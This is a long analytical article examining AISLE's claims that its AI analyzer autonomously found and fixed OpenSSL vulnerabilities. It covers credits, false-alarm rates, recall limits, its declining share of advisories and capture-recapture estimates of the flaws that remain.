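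People probably did much of the work after discovery. When OpenSSL had still not fixed CVE-2025-11187 after ten weeks, AISLE sent a second report, and somebody had to decide to send it. In a comment below AISLE's forum post, Fort wrote that most of the difficulty lies in finding the hardest bugs in the best-audited code, earning maintainers' trust and getting patches accepted.

### Three meanings of "autonomous"

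"Autonomous" could mean that no human chose the target, that no human took part before the system found a candidate flaw, or that no human took part before the report. A system could satisfy one of these without the others.

According to AISLE, the analyzer did not choose OpenSSL as a target on its own, and the research team validated the January findings before they were reported. AISLE has not described its checks on the September findings in as much detail, but its statement about reviewing reports on prominent projects presumably covers them.

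AISLE claims that no human took part before a candidate flaw emerged, and the pattern of reports is consistent with this. OpenSSL received seven between 13 and 21 December, on subjects as different as email encryption, QUIC and timestamps, which is a lot for a small team reading code by hand. That many would be less surprising from skilled researchers who steered an AI assistant throughout, so the pace of the reports doesn't show whether the search was autonomous.

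A much simpler tool shows that an autonomous search is at least possible. Fort's *System Over Model* introduced nano-analyzer, which AISLE released as open source in April 2026. A small, cheap model writes a security briefing on each source file, a second request to the model uses that briefing to look for flaws, and several rounds of sceptical review filter the results. The tool goes through every file and cannot run the code or decide what to examine next.

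Fort ran nano-analyzer on the core of the FreeBSD operating system, about 35,000 files with 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of candidate bugs passed the tool's own review. Fort ranked them by the tool's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely, partly with AI coding assistants. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed one. Fort chose FreeBSD, but nobody told the tool which lines to look at, so in this case no human took part in finding the candidates. Fort then decided which ones to report. The experiment doesn't show how AISLE found the OpenSSL flaws, and Fort expects nano-analyzer would miss most of them.

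The system's autonomy is limited even "before a candidate flaw emerged", because people build the system and write its instructions. The instructions for nano-analyzer include examples of common kinds of flaw. One commenter on AISLE's forum post, from an academic background, said that designers of such tools often strongly suspect what they will find and build the tool accordingly, and asked which of the analyzer's findings had surprised AISLE.

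An analyzer told to look for missing length checks still has to find the vulnerability itself, but a researcher who suspects a particular function and asks the analyzer to examine it has done part of the discovery. AISLE says its staff oversee and improve the analyzer as it works, so the claim of autonomy depends on what they changed during the OpenSSL search and when.

#### What the named credits show

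OpenSSL credits different people for finding different flaws, and AISLE sometimes credits individuals too. In April, Fort attributed five new OpenSSL vulnerabilities to the company's "autonomous AI system", then listed one of them as "Discovered by Igor Morgenstern". In May, Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* credited the researcher Joshua Rogers with discovering three flaws "using AISLE's AI system". That wording sounds more like a person using a powerful tool than a machine working alone.

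But credits don't reliably indicate how a vulnerability was found, as the FreeBSD case also shows. On 14 April 2026 Colin Percival, who leads FreeBSD's release engineering, asked researchers to disclose when they used AI to find vulnerabilities. FreeBSD's credits to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic include the words "using Claude", while its three credits to AISLE name only Rogers and the company's research team. Fort wrote that AISLE follows the same practice of openness as Anthropic.

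AISLE may have told FreeBSD about its use of AI in another way. Percival said that AI had found the issues in six of April's eight advisories. AISLE reported three of the eight and others reported five, so his six must include at least one of AISLE's. A credit that does not name an AI system therefore does not mean that a person found the flaw unaided. The names in OpenSSL's advisories do not refute AISLE's claim either. They show which employees took responsibility for which reports, and AISLE has not explained how it decides whom to name.

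AISLE comes closest to reporting without human involvement when it reviews proposed changes to OpenSSL. AISLE says in a customer story that a maintainer can start a review by mentioning the analyzer in a comment. Its agents then investigate, suggest a fix and explain their reasoning, and the maintainers discuss the suggestion before adopting it. AISLE does not mention any employee checking the suggestion before the maintainers see it. A person still chooses the target, and a proposed change is usually far smaller than the whole library.

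### What an outsider would need to check the claim

An outsider who wanted to test whether the analyzer found the fifteen flaws by itself would need several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Published for the fifteen OpenSSL findings | Nearest published substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Models used | Only that there were several, some of them Anthropic's | Full list for nano-analyzer |
| Computing cost | Nothing | Under $100 for a weekend of work with nano-analyzer |
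| False alarms per confirmed flaw | Nothing | Company figures for its products |
| Human hours | Nothing | 30 to 40 candidates reviewed for FreeBSD |
| Logs of the search | Nothing | Transcripts of later experiments, and public reviews of changes to OpenSSL |
| Outside replication | Nothing | A rerun of nano-analyzer |

AISLE has not named a model for the OpenSSL work, though a commenter on the January forum post asked which AI it was. Fort wrote that AISLE used Anthropic's models among others, but that other models gave the best results. Fort also said that the findings came before Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

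There is also no price for the OpenSSL search. AISLE's *Sovereign AI Cybersecurity Systems Are More Cost-Efficient Than Frontier Models* claims a tenfold advantage in cost-efficiency over the leading general models, but this refers to the company's current product. The Next Web noted that nobody had independently verified the claim, and that Mythos was not on general sale, which makes costs difficult to compare.

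#### False alarms

The number of false alarms matters most, because it largely determines how much work is left for people. If the analyzer proposed twenty flaws in OpenSSL and fifteen were real, researchers had little to do except confirm them. If it proposed several thousand, picking out the fifteen real ones was a large part of the discovery.

Language models can report many vulnerabilities that don't exist. In April, Fort gave seven models FreeBSD code in which developers had already fixed a known flaw. In 13 of 19 runs, the models wrongly reported that the code was still vulnerable. Fort concluded that the system around the model has to catch such errors.

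AISLE has published two figures on how well its products do this. The Next Web reported, and described as unverified, a company claim that fewer than 5% of Snapshot's findings are false. In September, AISLE wrote that its methods remove 95% of false alarms. These are different measures. Suppose a scan produces 1,000 candidates and 100 are real, which matches the 90% false alarm rate that AISLE attributes to older tools. Removing 95% of the 900 false ones leaves 45, so 31% of the remaining 145 candidates are still false. Getting that share below 5% would require removing more than 99% of the false alarms. Both of AISLE's figures can be right only if at least about half of the analyzer's candidates are real before filtering, or if the figures come from different tests.

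The only comparable figure for an open-source project from the same period concerns curl. AISLE wrote that it had privately reported more than 30 issues to the curl team, in addition to those it submitted through the project's reward programme, and that most were valid. That is a good rate for reports, but researchers may have removed the analyzer's worst suggestions before sending them. AISLE has not said how many of its reports to OpenSSL the maintainers rejected.

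#### Replication

OpenSSL accepted and fixed all fifteen of AISLE's findings, which independently confirms that the flaws were real but doesn't show how AISLE found them. Schneier's endorsement doesn't add independent evidence about the method either, because it is mostly a long quotation from Fort.

The only outside test among these sources is *System Over Model, Tested*, in which clearbluejar ran nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files. The test used two models that anyone can download, to see whether they would find a flaw that Mythos had found earlier. Both seemed to miss it at first, but a second run put that result in doubt. Even when the code is public, repeating a search is evidently not straightforward, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

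In a proper test, an outsider would run the analyzer, without hints, on all of OpenSSL's code as it was in early August 2025, before AISLE's first report. The tester would record every candidate vulnerability and every human decision. The models would also have to predate the public fixes, since a newer model's training data might describe the vulnerabilities. AISLE could most easily provide this evidence by releasing its original logs, if it kept them.

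## Who wrote the fixes, and what was caught before release

Users remain exposed to a reported vulnerability until someone fixes the code. An OpenSSL patch has to work on every supported branch that has the flaw, and the surrounding code may differ between branches. The patch must also follow the project's coding style, satisfy maintainers who have worked on the code for years, and avoid breaking programs that depend on the library. Fort lists much the same requirements and argues that most vulnerability research stops at discovery.

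Some fixes are much harder to write than others. The September flaw in the HTTP client took a single line to add the missing zero byte, while the SM2 leak needed a different method of modular inversion. A good fix may also go beyond the report. Beck, for example, corrected a second timestamp function that had the same error as the one AISLE reported.

Maintainers who receive a proposed patch may use it as written, modify it, or write their own after reading it. A patch that only informed the maintainers' own fix is much weaker evidence that AISLE's system can repair code than one they used.

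### Ten fixes for twenty vulnerabilities

In April 2026 OpenSSL published seven more vulnerabilities and named AISLE among the reporters of five, which brought the company's total to twenty. Fort wrote that AISLE's platform had generated the fixes for ten of the twenty. The advisories support that number as a count of fixes credited to AISLE employees. OpenSSL credited Fort with all three fixes in September 2025. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]* credited AISLE staff with five of the twelve fixes in January 2026, and OpenSSL (2026) credited them with two more in April.

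| Vulnerability | Published | Severity | Developers of the fix, according to the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9230 (CMS length check) | September 2025 | Moderate | Stanislav Fort, Viktor Dukhovni |
| CVE-2025-9231 (SM2 timing) | September 2025 | Moderate | Stanislav Fort |
| CVE-2025-9232 (HTTP client) | September 2025 | Low | Stanislav Fort |
| CVE-2025-15468 (QUIC) | January 2026 | Low | Stanislav Fort |
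| CVE-2025-66199 (compressed certificates) | January 2026 | Low | Tomas Dulka, Stanislav Fort |
| CVE-2025-68160 (line-buffering filter) | January 2026 | Low | Stanislav Fort, Neil Horman |
| CVE-2025-69418 (OCB mode) | January 2026 | Low | Stanislav Fort |
| CVE-2025-69421 (PKCS#12 decryption) | January 2026 | Low | Luigino Camastra |
| CVE-2026-28386 (AES-CFB) | April 2026 | Low | Stanislav Fort, Pavel Kohout |
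| CVE-2026-28388 (lists of revoked certificates) | April 2026 | Low | Igor Morgenstern |

Dukhovni and Horman do not work for AISLE. OpenSSL's developers wrote the other ten fixes, including those for January's one High-severity and one Moderate-severity vulnerability. AISLE had little chance to supply patches for two of the ten, CVE-2026-28389 and CVE-2026-28390, because it reported them eight days before the release, after several other people had.

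The credits show who developed a fix but not how much of AISLE's proposed patch the maintainers kept. Fort described each case only for the September fixes. OpenSSL used the one-line patch for the HTTP client directly. It adopted the logic of the CMS patch, "reformulated for clarity", which is consistent with Dukhovni sharing the credit. For the SM2 leak, it "adopted our approach", which could mean anything from light editing to a new patch built on the same idea. OpenSSL credits Fort alone with that fix, so a sole credit doesn't prove that the maintainers used a patch unchanged.

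In January, AISLE wrote that OpenSSL had incorporated its recommended fixes "directly" for five vulnerabilities, although Horman shares the credit for one. By April, Fort was describing all the credited fixes as accepted "as-is or with minor adaptation", which is a weaker claim but still slightly more than the October account supports for SM2.

AISLE claims less for the remaining January fixes, saying only that in each case its proposals "either informed or were directly adopted by the OpenSSL team." It had used the same sentence about the September flaws. An outsider cannot check whether a proposal informed someone else's patch. According to Beck's notes, LibreSSL had already fixed some of the type confusion errors, so that work may also have helped.

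#### Anthropic's name on an AISLE fix

Alex Gaynor of Anthropic also reported CVE-2026-28386, some weeks after AISLE. OpenSSL's advisory lists Gaynor only as an independent reporter, but its vulnerability list also names Gaynor as a developer of the fix. The CVE record that GCVE displays has the same three names.

AISLE's own accounts conflict too. Fort wrote that AISLE developed the fix "that OpenSSL directly used", but in another post about the April release, AISLE described the flaw as "simultaneously reported and fixed by Alex Gaynor".

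The extra name could be a copying error, since the entry has identical names under "Found by" and "Fix developed by". But OpenSSL does not routinely copy finders into the second field. For CVE-2026-28389, it lists eight finders and only Horman as the developer of the fix. Gaynor may instead have sent a patch that was much the same as AISLE's, or one that the maintainers combined with it. In each case AISLE had a part in the fix, so its total of ten stands, but OpenSSL credits only seven of the ten to AISLE alone.

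#### Repairs outside the count

The ten do not include fixes for flaws that never received a CVE number. OpenSSL (2025) lists LuiginoC among the new contributors for September 2025. This user, who appears from the username to be Luigino Camastra of AISLE, corrected an arithmetic error that could make the library read out of bounds. In a comment on Kulveit's post, Fort wrote that OpenSSL had fixed some of the flaws AISLE reported in 2025 without assigning a CVE, and called this normal.

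Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has a much lower opinion of AI repairs. He told FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, that the patches AI tools propose "are never good", according to Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*. If AISLE's system wrote its patches, as the company says, OpenSSL's acceptance of them is evidence against Stenberg's claim. Most of the patches were probably small, though, so they provide little evidence about larger repairs.

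On 10 June, OpenSSL (2026) announced a policy that requires anyone who uses AI for more than a trivial part of a contribution to say so in the note on the change and sign an updated licence agreement. The old agreement assumed that the contributor was the author, but in most countries nobody can hold copyright in work that AI has generated entirely. OpenSSL also asks for the name of the tool and the model, and requires a person to read, understand and test the code and take responsibility for it. The policy came two months after the last of AISLE's ten fixes, so it doesn't show how much of them AI wrote.

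### Flaws caught before release

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. Other developers can comment on it before a maintainer merges it into the main code, and in OpenSSL anyone can read it. If someone catches a flaw before the next release, even after the merge, ordinary users never receive the flaw.

The best-documented case, in pull request 28300, is a double-free that AISLE found in OpenSSL's code for OCSP certificate checks. A double-free releases the same piece of memory twice, which can corrupt the program's record of which memory is in use and cause a crash or worse. Fort quotes the note on the repair, which credits AISLE with proposing a fix but not with writing the final code: "Issue and a proposed fix reported by Stanislav Fort (Aisle Research)."

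Fort gives much less detail about a flaw in RSA-OAEP, a method of preparing a short message for encryption with RSA. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Fort names no pull request, so a reader can't easily look up what happened.

In January AISLE mentioned six findings that OpenSSL had fixed before the code appeared in a release. It did not list them, so it is unclear whether they include the OCSP and RSA-OAEP flaws. ITOps Times cited the six alongside the twelve vulnerabilities as proof that autonomous security systems work, without mentioning that the six had never reached a release.

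Two flaws that AISLE later reported first appeared in OpenSSL 3.6, released in October 2025. One was a different double-free, in the handling of OCSP responses. Red Hat's *Bug 2481886 (CVE-2026-35188)* reproduces OpenSSL's description, which rates it Moderate. Wang Kenaz of the University of Illinois reported it on 17 March 2026, nine days before Guido Vranken of AISLE did. The other was the AES-CFB flaw that AISLE reported in January. AISLE was already searching OpenSSL in the last months before version 3.6 came out, so it either missed these two flaws or did not examine the code in time.

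### AISLE's reviews of pull requests

The OpenSSL Foundation adopted the analyzer after the January release, according to an AISLE customer story. AISLE says on its review bot's page that the bot runs only when someone tags it in a comment, and then posts its findings within minutes.

Elsewhere, AISLE says that the analyzer reviews OpenSSL's pull requests "as they open", which would mean that maintainers don't have to request a review. The arrangement may have changed, or the wording may be imprecise. The difference affects how to interpret any results, because if maintainers choose when to use the analyzer, they will probably use it on changes that already worry them.

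The dates pose a similar problem. Fort wrote that AISLE's work on pull requests had prevented several vulnerabilities "throughout 2025", but AISLE only began searching OpenSSL that August, and the Foundation adopted the analyzer later still. AISLE probably made the 2025 catches by examining public pull requests on its own initiative.

AISLE has published only a few examples of the results. In one, a review of pull request 24551, a change to TLS 1.2 servers, the analyzer reported one potential flaw and rated it Medium. AISLE doesn't say whether the maintainers agreed. In the customer story, Matt Caswell, the Foundation's executive director, discusses one proposed fix, and another maintainer calls a suggestion valid while considering an alternative. The story also includes a claim that OpenSSL now repairs flaws faster, but no figures.

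*How AISLE is helping secure critical open source projects*, by Vlcek, gives more detail about OpenClaw, a fast-growing AI project that uses the same bot. One OpenClaw maintainer asked for a review, fixed two medium-severity findings and merged the change within 25 minutes. In another review, the project judged one of the analyzer's two findings to be an intentional design choice. Vlcek describes no such cases for OpenSSL.

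#### Why these findings cannot be added to the CVEs

A flaw caught before release gets no CVE number, advisory or severity rating from OpenSSL. The only public record may be a comment on a pull request or a line in a commit message. There may not even be a comment, because users of the commercial version can send findings to a private dashboard instead, according to AISLE's *SHIP WITH CONFIDENCE*.

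Adding January's six pre-release findings to that month's twelve vulnerabilities would therefore combine two different kinds of finding. The maintainers had decided that each of the twelve had security consequences for users of a released version, which they did not have to decide about the six. Committers and automated tools also check new code, so they might have caught the six before release. Nobody counts the flaws that human reviewers catch in pull requests, so AISLE's six can't be compared with a human total.

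Successful prevention would also lower AISLE's best-known figure, the number of CVEs it has reported, because flaws caught before release would not become CVEs. A more useful measure would cover all the pull requests the analyzer reviewed in a given period, counting how many of its findings the maintainers accepted and how many vulnerabilities other people later found in the same code. Much of this information is public for OpenSSL, but AISLE has not published such a count.

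### The work that reports create

According to AISLE's customer story, the OpenSSL Foundation has seven engineers and was receiving large numbers of AI-generated security reports before it adopted the analyzer. Someone has to read each report and test whether the flaw is real, even if the report turns out to be a duplicate. For example, six people or teams separately reported CVE-2026-28389 between 13 February and 30 March 2026, and AISLE was the last.

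The curl project had run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for vulnerability reports, since April 2019, with rewards from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that it would stop on 31 January 2026. He estimated that one report in six had once described a real security flaw, but that the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30.

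Some of these reports took a long time to dismiss. In May 2025 someone reported an attack on curl's HTTP/3 code and included fake output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. The output referred to a function that did not exist. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to find and invent problems.

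Reports that include steps to reproduce the flaw, as AISLE says its own did, are much easier to check. But good reports also create work. In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that curl had stopped getting junk reports and was now getting more reports of higher quality. By late May, he wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that the pressure was unlike any the team had experienced (quoted in Willison, 2026).

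AISLE supplied sound patches for five of the January vulnerabilities and left OpenSSL's developers to write the fixes for seven. Its patches saved the maintainers some work, although they still had to review each one.

### How much the maintainers' praise proves

OpenSSL's maintainers speak well of AISLE. In the January announcement, Mraz praised the quality of the reports and the company's "constructive collaboration", and Caswell appreciated its "responsible disclosures". In the later customer story, Caswell says using AISLE has "increased our confidence in the security of the code we ship", and Mraz compares it to "a very fast colleague".

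All of these statements appear in AISLE's own publications, and the company chose which ones to print. ITOps Times also carried Mraz's January statement, but in an article about AISLE's announcement, so it is not a second source. OpenSSL, a project with a small budget, also has reason to be polite about a company that gives it a useful product. The OpenSSL Foundation's *Our Supporters* lists AISLE as an in-kind supporter, meaning one that gives goods or services instead of money, for access to the analyzer. The same list includes Black Duck, which provides Coverity, and IBM, which provides systems for testing.

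The praise may still be sincere, but it is too general to show how good AISLE's work is. Neither Mraz nor Caswell says how many of AISLE's reports OpenSSL rejected, or how AISLE's patches compare with other people's. OpenSSL's decisions are better evidence, because it accepted AISLE's first patches in September 2025, months before it adopted the analyzer, and a bad patch would have harmed OpenSSL's users. When OpenSSL introduced its AI policy in June, it wrote on its website that AI models had discovered many of the recently fixed vulnerabilities, though it did not name AISLE.

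AISLE also publishes praise from Stenberg, who calls its product "a powerful analyzer". The praise is somewhat more credible because Stenberg has often criticised AI-generated reports. At FOSDEM, Stenberg said AI tools had helped find more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods had missed. However, curl uses several such tools, and Stenberg did not say how many of the bugs AISLE's tool had found.

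## What a share of the published vulnerabilities measures

AISLE's headline for January 2026, "12 out of 12", is the company's share of the vulnerabilities OpenSSL published on one day that month. It does not measure recall, which is the fraction of all the flaws present that a search finds. Nobody can calculate AISLE's recall in OpenSSL because the total number of flaws in the library is unknown.

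A company can have a perfect share and poor recall. Suppose a library has 100 flaws and only one company is looking for them. If it finds 12, its share is 100% and its recall is 12%. If other teams then find 40 of the remaining flaws, the company's share drops to 12 of 52, or 23%, while its recall stays the same. A share therefore depends on both the company's skill and how hard others search.

### The tally from September 2025 to December 2026

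OpenSSL published at least 81 vulnerabilities between 30 September 2025 and 1 December 2026. The table counts a vulnerability as AISLE's if OpenSSL names one of the company's researchers as a reporter, even if it also names other people.

| Advisory | Vulnerabilities | Credited to AISLE | AISLE's that others also reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 27 January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
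| 13 March 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 April 2026 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 June 2026 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 August 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 August 2026 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 September 2026 | 14 | – | – |
| 10 November 2026 | 5 | – | – |
| 17 November 2026 | 3 | – | – |
| 24 November 2026 | 4 | – | – |
| 1 December 2026 | 4 | – | – |

*OpenSSLの脆弱性* (面, 2026), a post on a Japanese security blog, lists 14 vulnerabilities for September and 16 for the releases of 1 December. OpenSSL had already announced 12 of those 16 in its weekly November summaries of Low-severity issues. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026) lists three for 17 November, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件 QUICなどでサービス停止のおそれ、修正版は12月1日* (2026) reports four for 24 November. These summaries do not name the reporters, so the dashes mean that the number is unknown, not zero.

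The true total may be slightly higher. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-121481* (2026) describes another OpenSSL vulnerability, dated 18 November, that is not among the 16.

By the end of August, AISLE had reported 22 of 51 vulnerabilities, or 43%. But its share fell from all 15 in the first two advisories to two of the 28 published from June to August.

#### Was April the "third consecutive" release?

In April, Fort called that month's release the third consecutive OpenSSL security release with AISLE findings. That is correct for releases but would be wrong for advisories. On 13 March, between the January and April releases, OpenSSL announced CVE-2026-2673, a Low-severity flaw that could make a TLS 1.3 server choose a less preferred key agreement method. Viktor Dukhovni found and fixed it, and OpenSSL made no release for it at the time.

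AISLE's "5 of 7" for April is correct only for that month's advisory. AISLE described the seven as the issues patched in version 3.5.6. That version did fix seven vulnerabilities, but AISLE reported only four of them. The seven fixed in 3.5.6 include the March flaw, whose fix reached users in April, but not CVE-2026-28386, which exists only in branch 3.6. Version 3.6.2 fixed eight vulnerabilities, of which AISLE reported five.

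#### The company's own totals

AISLE has published several totals, which are consistent but cover different sets of vulnerabilities. "13 of 14" covers only those with 2025 CVE numbers. AISLE's 13 are three from September and ten from January, and the other one is the May 2025 flaw in the command-line tool. "15" adds the two from January with 2026 numbers, and "20" adds the five from April. June's two bring the total to 22.

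Some descriptions of these totals are wrong. Fort's April post says that AISLE found "three of four CVEs in September 2025", but four is the total for the whole year. AISLE reported all three vulnerabilities in the September release, so the error understates its share.

The company's other April post contains two errors that favour the company. It says that AISLE found 20 vulnerabilities in the six months since October 2025, but OpenSSL had already published three of them in September. It also calls CVE-2025-15467 the first high-severity issue discovered since 2022, but in February 2025 OpenSSL had published a high-severity vulnerability found by Apple.

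### An upper limit on recall

Calculating recall requires the total number of flaws, which is unknown, but later discoveries provide a minimum. OpenSSL's index for branch 3.6 lists the versions each vulnerability affects, so a reader can count the vulnerabilities already present in version 3.6.0, released in October 2025. OpenSSL fixed 12 of these in January 2026 and published 25 more from March to June.

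January's "12 out of 12" was therefore at most 12 of 37, or about a third, of the vulnerabilities in version 3.6.0. AISLE later reported seven of the other 25, bringing its total to 19 of 37, or just over half. All ten vulnerabilities published in August also affect branch 3.6. If they were also in version 3.6.0, which is likely for most of them, AISLE's share drops to 19 of 47, or 40%. That share will fall further as other people find more vulnerabilities in that version.

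These are limits on what AISLE achieved in OpenSSL, and the analyzer may do better on the code it examines. In June and August, for example, OpenSSL published five vulnerabilities in its handling of CMP, the protocol for requesting and renewing certificates, and AISLE reported none of them. AISLE may have missed them or never searched that code, and it has not published a list of the code it searched.

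The count also depends on what OpenSSL accepts as a vulnerability. 1seal (2026) describes a fault in how OpenSSL 3.6 checked OCSP responses, which Oleh Konko reported privately on 14 February 2026. On 9 March the maintainers classed it as an ordinary bug and asked for a public pull request. They merged the fix twelve days later and assigned no CVE number. A stricter or looser policy would change AISLE's total and everyone else's.

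### Later flaws in code where AISLE had already found one

AISLE certainly examined the places where it reported flaws. In June 2026 OpenSSL published three more vulnerabilities in those places, all reported by other people:

| AISLE's finding | Date of AISLE's report | Later vulnerability | Oldest branch affected | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9230, password-protected CMS messages | 9 August 2025 | CVE-2026-9076 | 1.0.2 | Low |
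| CVE-2025-11187, PBMAC1 in PKCS#12 files | 11 September 2025 | CVE-2026-34181 | 3.4 | Low |
| CVE-2025-15467, AuthEnvelopedData in CMS | 14 December 2025 | CVE-2026-34182 | 3.0 | Moderate |

A flaw found later counts against an earlier search only if it existed at the time of that search. These three did, since OpenSSL lists each as affecting its branches from their first versions, released months or years before AISLE's report. The repair of AISLE's finding did not introduce any of them. When a repair introduces a flaw, OpenSSL names the exact patch release, as it did for the missing terminator in the HTTP client.

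Bhabani Sankar Das and Haruki Oyama of Waseda University found CVE-2026-9076 in the same function that OpenSSL had fixed for CVE-2025-9230. The function tests a few check bytes after unwrapping a key. It first confirms that there is enough data to test, but this step did not work for every type of cipher, so OpenSSL could read slightly past the end of the data. The extra bytes never reach an attacker, and a crash is unlikely.

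CVE-2026-34181 is even closer to a flaw AISLE had reported, in which a PKCS#12 file could specify a key too long for OpenSSL's buffer. In CVE-2026-34181, the file could specify a key that was too short. With the shortest possible key, someone who did not know the password had a 1 in 256 chance of getting a forged file accepted. AISLE and the maintainers had both looked at the key length, but neither saw that it needed a sensible minimum as well as a maximum.

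In CVE-2026-34182, OpenSSL did not check that AuthEnvelopedData messages used a cipher that authenticates their content, or that the authentication tag was long enough to be secure. An attacker might therefore get an altered message accepted or, if the application revealed whether decryption had succeeded, gradually gain much the same power as someone with the message's key. The flaw does not crash the program, and finding it requires understanding what the check is for, so language models should be better than older tools at spotting this kind of error.

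The analyzer may not have noticed the flaws, AISLE's researchers may have dismissed them as false alarms, or AISLE may have moved on after its first finding. AISLE's process as a whole missed all three vulnerabilities, even though AISLE had studied the code closely enough to report on it and, for the CMS function, to write a patch. OpenSSL's developers also missed all three.

These cases prove that AISLE's recall was below 100% even in code it had examined, but not how far below, because they were selected after the missed flaws were known. A fair estimate would start from all fifteen places where AISLE found the flaws that were fixed in September and January, and count the additional flaws in each.

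Two more examples are less direct. AISLE reported a Low-severity flaw in PKCS#7 signature handling in January, and in June OpenSSL published CVE-2026-45447, a High-severity vulnerability in PKCS#7 signature verification that affects every branch back to 1.0.2. In August, Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]* described a type confusion in CMP that dates back at least to branch 3.0. AISLE had reported the same mistake three times in January, but the faulty code in CMP gets the value through a different function, which may be why a search for the earlier pattern did not find it.

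### Why AISLE's share fell

If AISLE had kept its April share of five in seven, it would have reported about 13 of June's 18 vulnerabilities instead of two. The number it reported also fell, from twelve to five, then two, then none, so a good explanation has to cover the decline in both share and number.

#### More people searching

Many more people were searching OpenSSL by the summer. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic is named on seven of the June vulnerabilities. Das, for whom OpenSSL lists no employer, is named on six published from June to August. The security firm Trail of Bits, which had audited OpenSSL two years earlier, reported four of the nine published on 25 August, two of them with OpenAI. Amazon Web Services, Red Hat and the Rochester Institute of Technology each reported one of the others.

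It also became more common for people to report the same vulnerability independently, as one would expect with more people searching. Only one of the 15 vulnerabilities in the first two advisories had a second reporter from outside AISLE. From April to August, at least 14 vulnerabilities had two or more reporters who seem to have worked separately. Three people reported the same QUIC flaw, on 27 July, 1 August and 16 August.

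Competition explains the fall in AISLE's share well, but not the fall in the number of vulnerabilities credited to it. OpenSSL usually credits everyone who independently reports a flaw before publication, even if they report it late. In April it credited AISLE for CVE-2026-28389, although AISLE was the last to report it. If AISLE had reported any of the August vulnerabilities before publication, the advisory would probably have credited it.

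#### Work on other software

AISLE was working on other software. The posts listed on its website for 24 June to 2 September 2026 cover curl, FFmpeg (a widely used program for audio and video), three database systems and several code editors, but not OpenSSL. They announce eight CVEs in the databases and at least six each in curl and FFmpeg. A small company with a product to sell could easily have decided that it no longer needed OpenSSL to demonstrate that product.

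AISLE's reviews of OpenSSL's pull requests may also have prevented some CVEs, but only in new code. Most of the June and August vulnerabilities were in older code.

#### The easier flaws running out

AISLE may have found most of what its analyzer could find, and the types of flaw offer some support for this. AISLE's seven findings from April and June are all memory errors or null pointer errors, while Gaynor's seven from June are all failures of cryptographic or certificate checks, such as a typing error that made OpenSSL verify a new root certificate against the wrong one. If the analyzer was weaker at finding failures of this second kind, AISLE could have run short of flaws to report while many remained for others to find.

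However, there were still simple flaws to find. One of June's vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-42766, is a crash that occurs when a CMS message lacks an optional field. Two of AISLE's April findings were the same kind of mistake in other parts of CMS. None of the five people named as finders of the June flaw is from AISLE. August's advisory includes a double-free, a missing type check and a null pointer, all kinds of error that AISLE had found before.

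#### The timing of releases

OpenSSL publishes vulnerabilities in batches, so the date of a release can move a finding from one total to the next. AISLE reported CVE-2026-28386 on 6 January, before the last two of the flaws fixed that month were reported. If OpenSSL had published it with those flaws, AISLE would have had 13 of 13 in January and four of six in April. Timing can shift a share by a few points, but it cannot explain the difference between five in seven and two in 18.

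The best-supported explanation for AISLE's lower share is that more searchers were looking for vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. Its count probably fell mainly because it turned to other software, though the analyzer's limits may also have contributed. AISLE has not disclosed how much computing and staff time it spent on OpenSSL each month, which one would need to know to separate these two effects on the count.

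### Estimating the flaws that remain

When two people search the same code independently, the overlap between their results gives a clue to how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If most are, the lake has few unmarked fish.

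Suppose team A finds 12 flaws in a library and team B finds 10, with 4 flaws on both lists. Team A found 4 of team B's 10, or 40%. If team B's flaws are typical of all the flaws in the library, team A's recall is about 40% overall, and the total is about 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30. In general:

Estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) ÷ findings in common

The teams have found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain.

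The formula gives an estimate of little value when applied to AISLE and Gaynor. In April and June, AISLE reported seven vulnerabilities and Gaynor eight, with one in common, CVE-2026-28386. The estimated total is 7 × 8 ÷ 1 = 56. With two in common it would be 28, and with none the formula would give no estimate. OpenSSL published 65 vulnerabilities from April to December, though some of those were in newer code.

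Besides relying on small numbers, the method assumes that the total number of flaws stays the same while people search. But OpenSSL released versions 4.0 and 4.1 during 2026, and both new features and faulty fixes can add flaws.

Caught fish also go back into the lake and can be caught again, but OpenSSL repairs and publishes each flaw, so nobody else can discover it afterwards. A second team could independently report one of January's twelve flaws only between AISLE's report and the release, a median of 43 days. The small overlap between those twelve and other people's findings is therefore poor evidence that many flaws remained.

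The method also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, or at least that the flaws one team finds easily are no easier than average for the other. If some flaws are easy for everyone, both teams find the same ones, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If the teams specialise in different kinds of flaw, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. AISLE's memory errors and Gaynor's faulty checks suggest specialisation, but the missing optional field that five people reported suggests that some flaws are easy for everyone. Both biases may be present, and nobody can tell which is larger.

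Finally, the searchers must not influence each other, but anyone can learn from an advisory where to look. On 9 June, OpenSSL disclosed two flaws in version 3.6's new OCSP checks. Six days later, Das reported a third, a memory leak, and Zhenzhe Shao reported the same leak four days after that. OpenSSL (2026) published it on 5 August. Das and Shao reported the leak independently, but the 9 June disclosures may have prompted both of them to look there.

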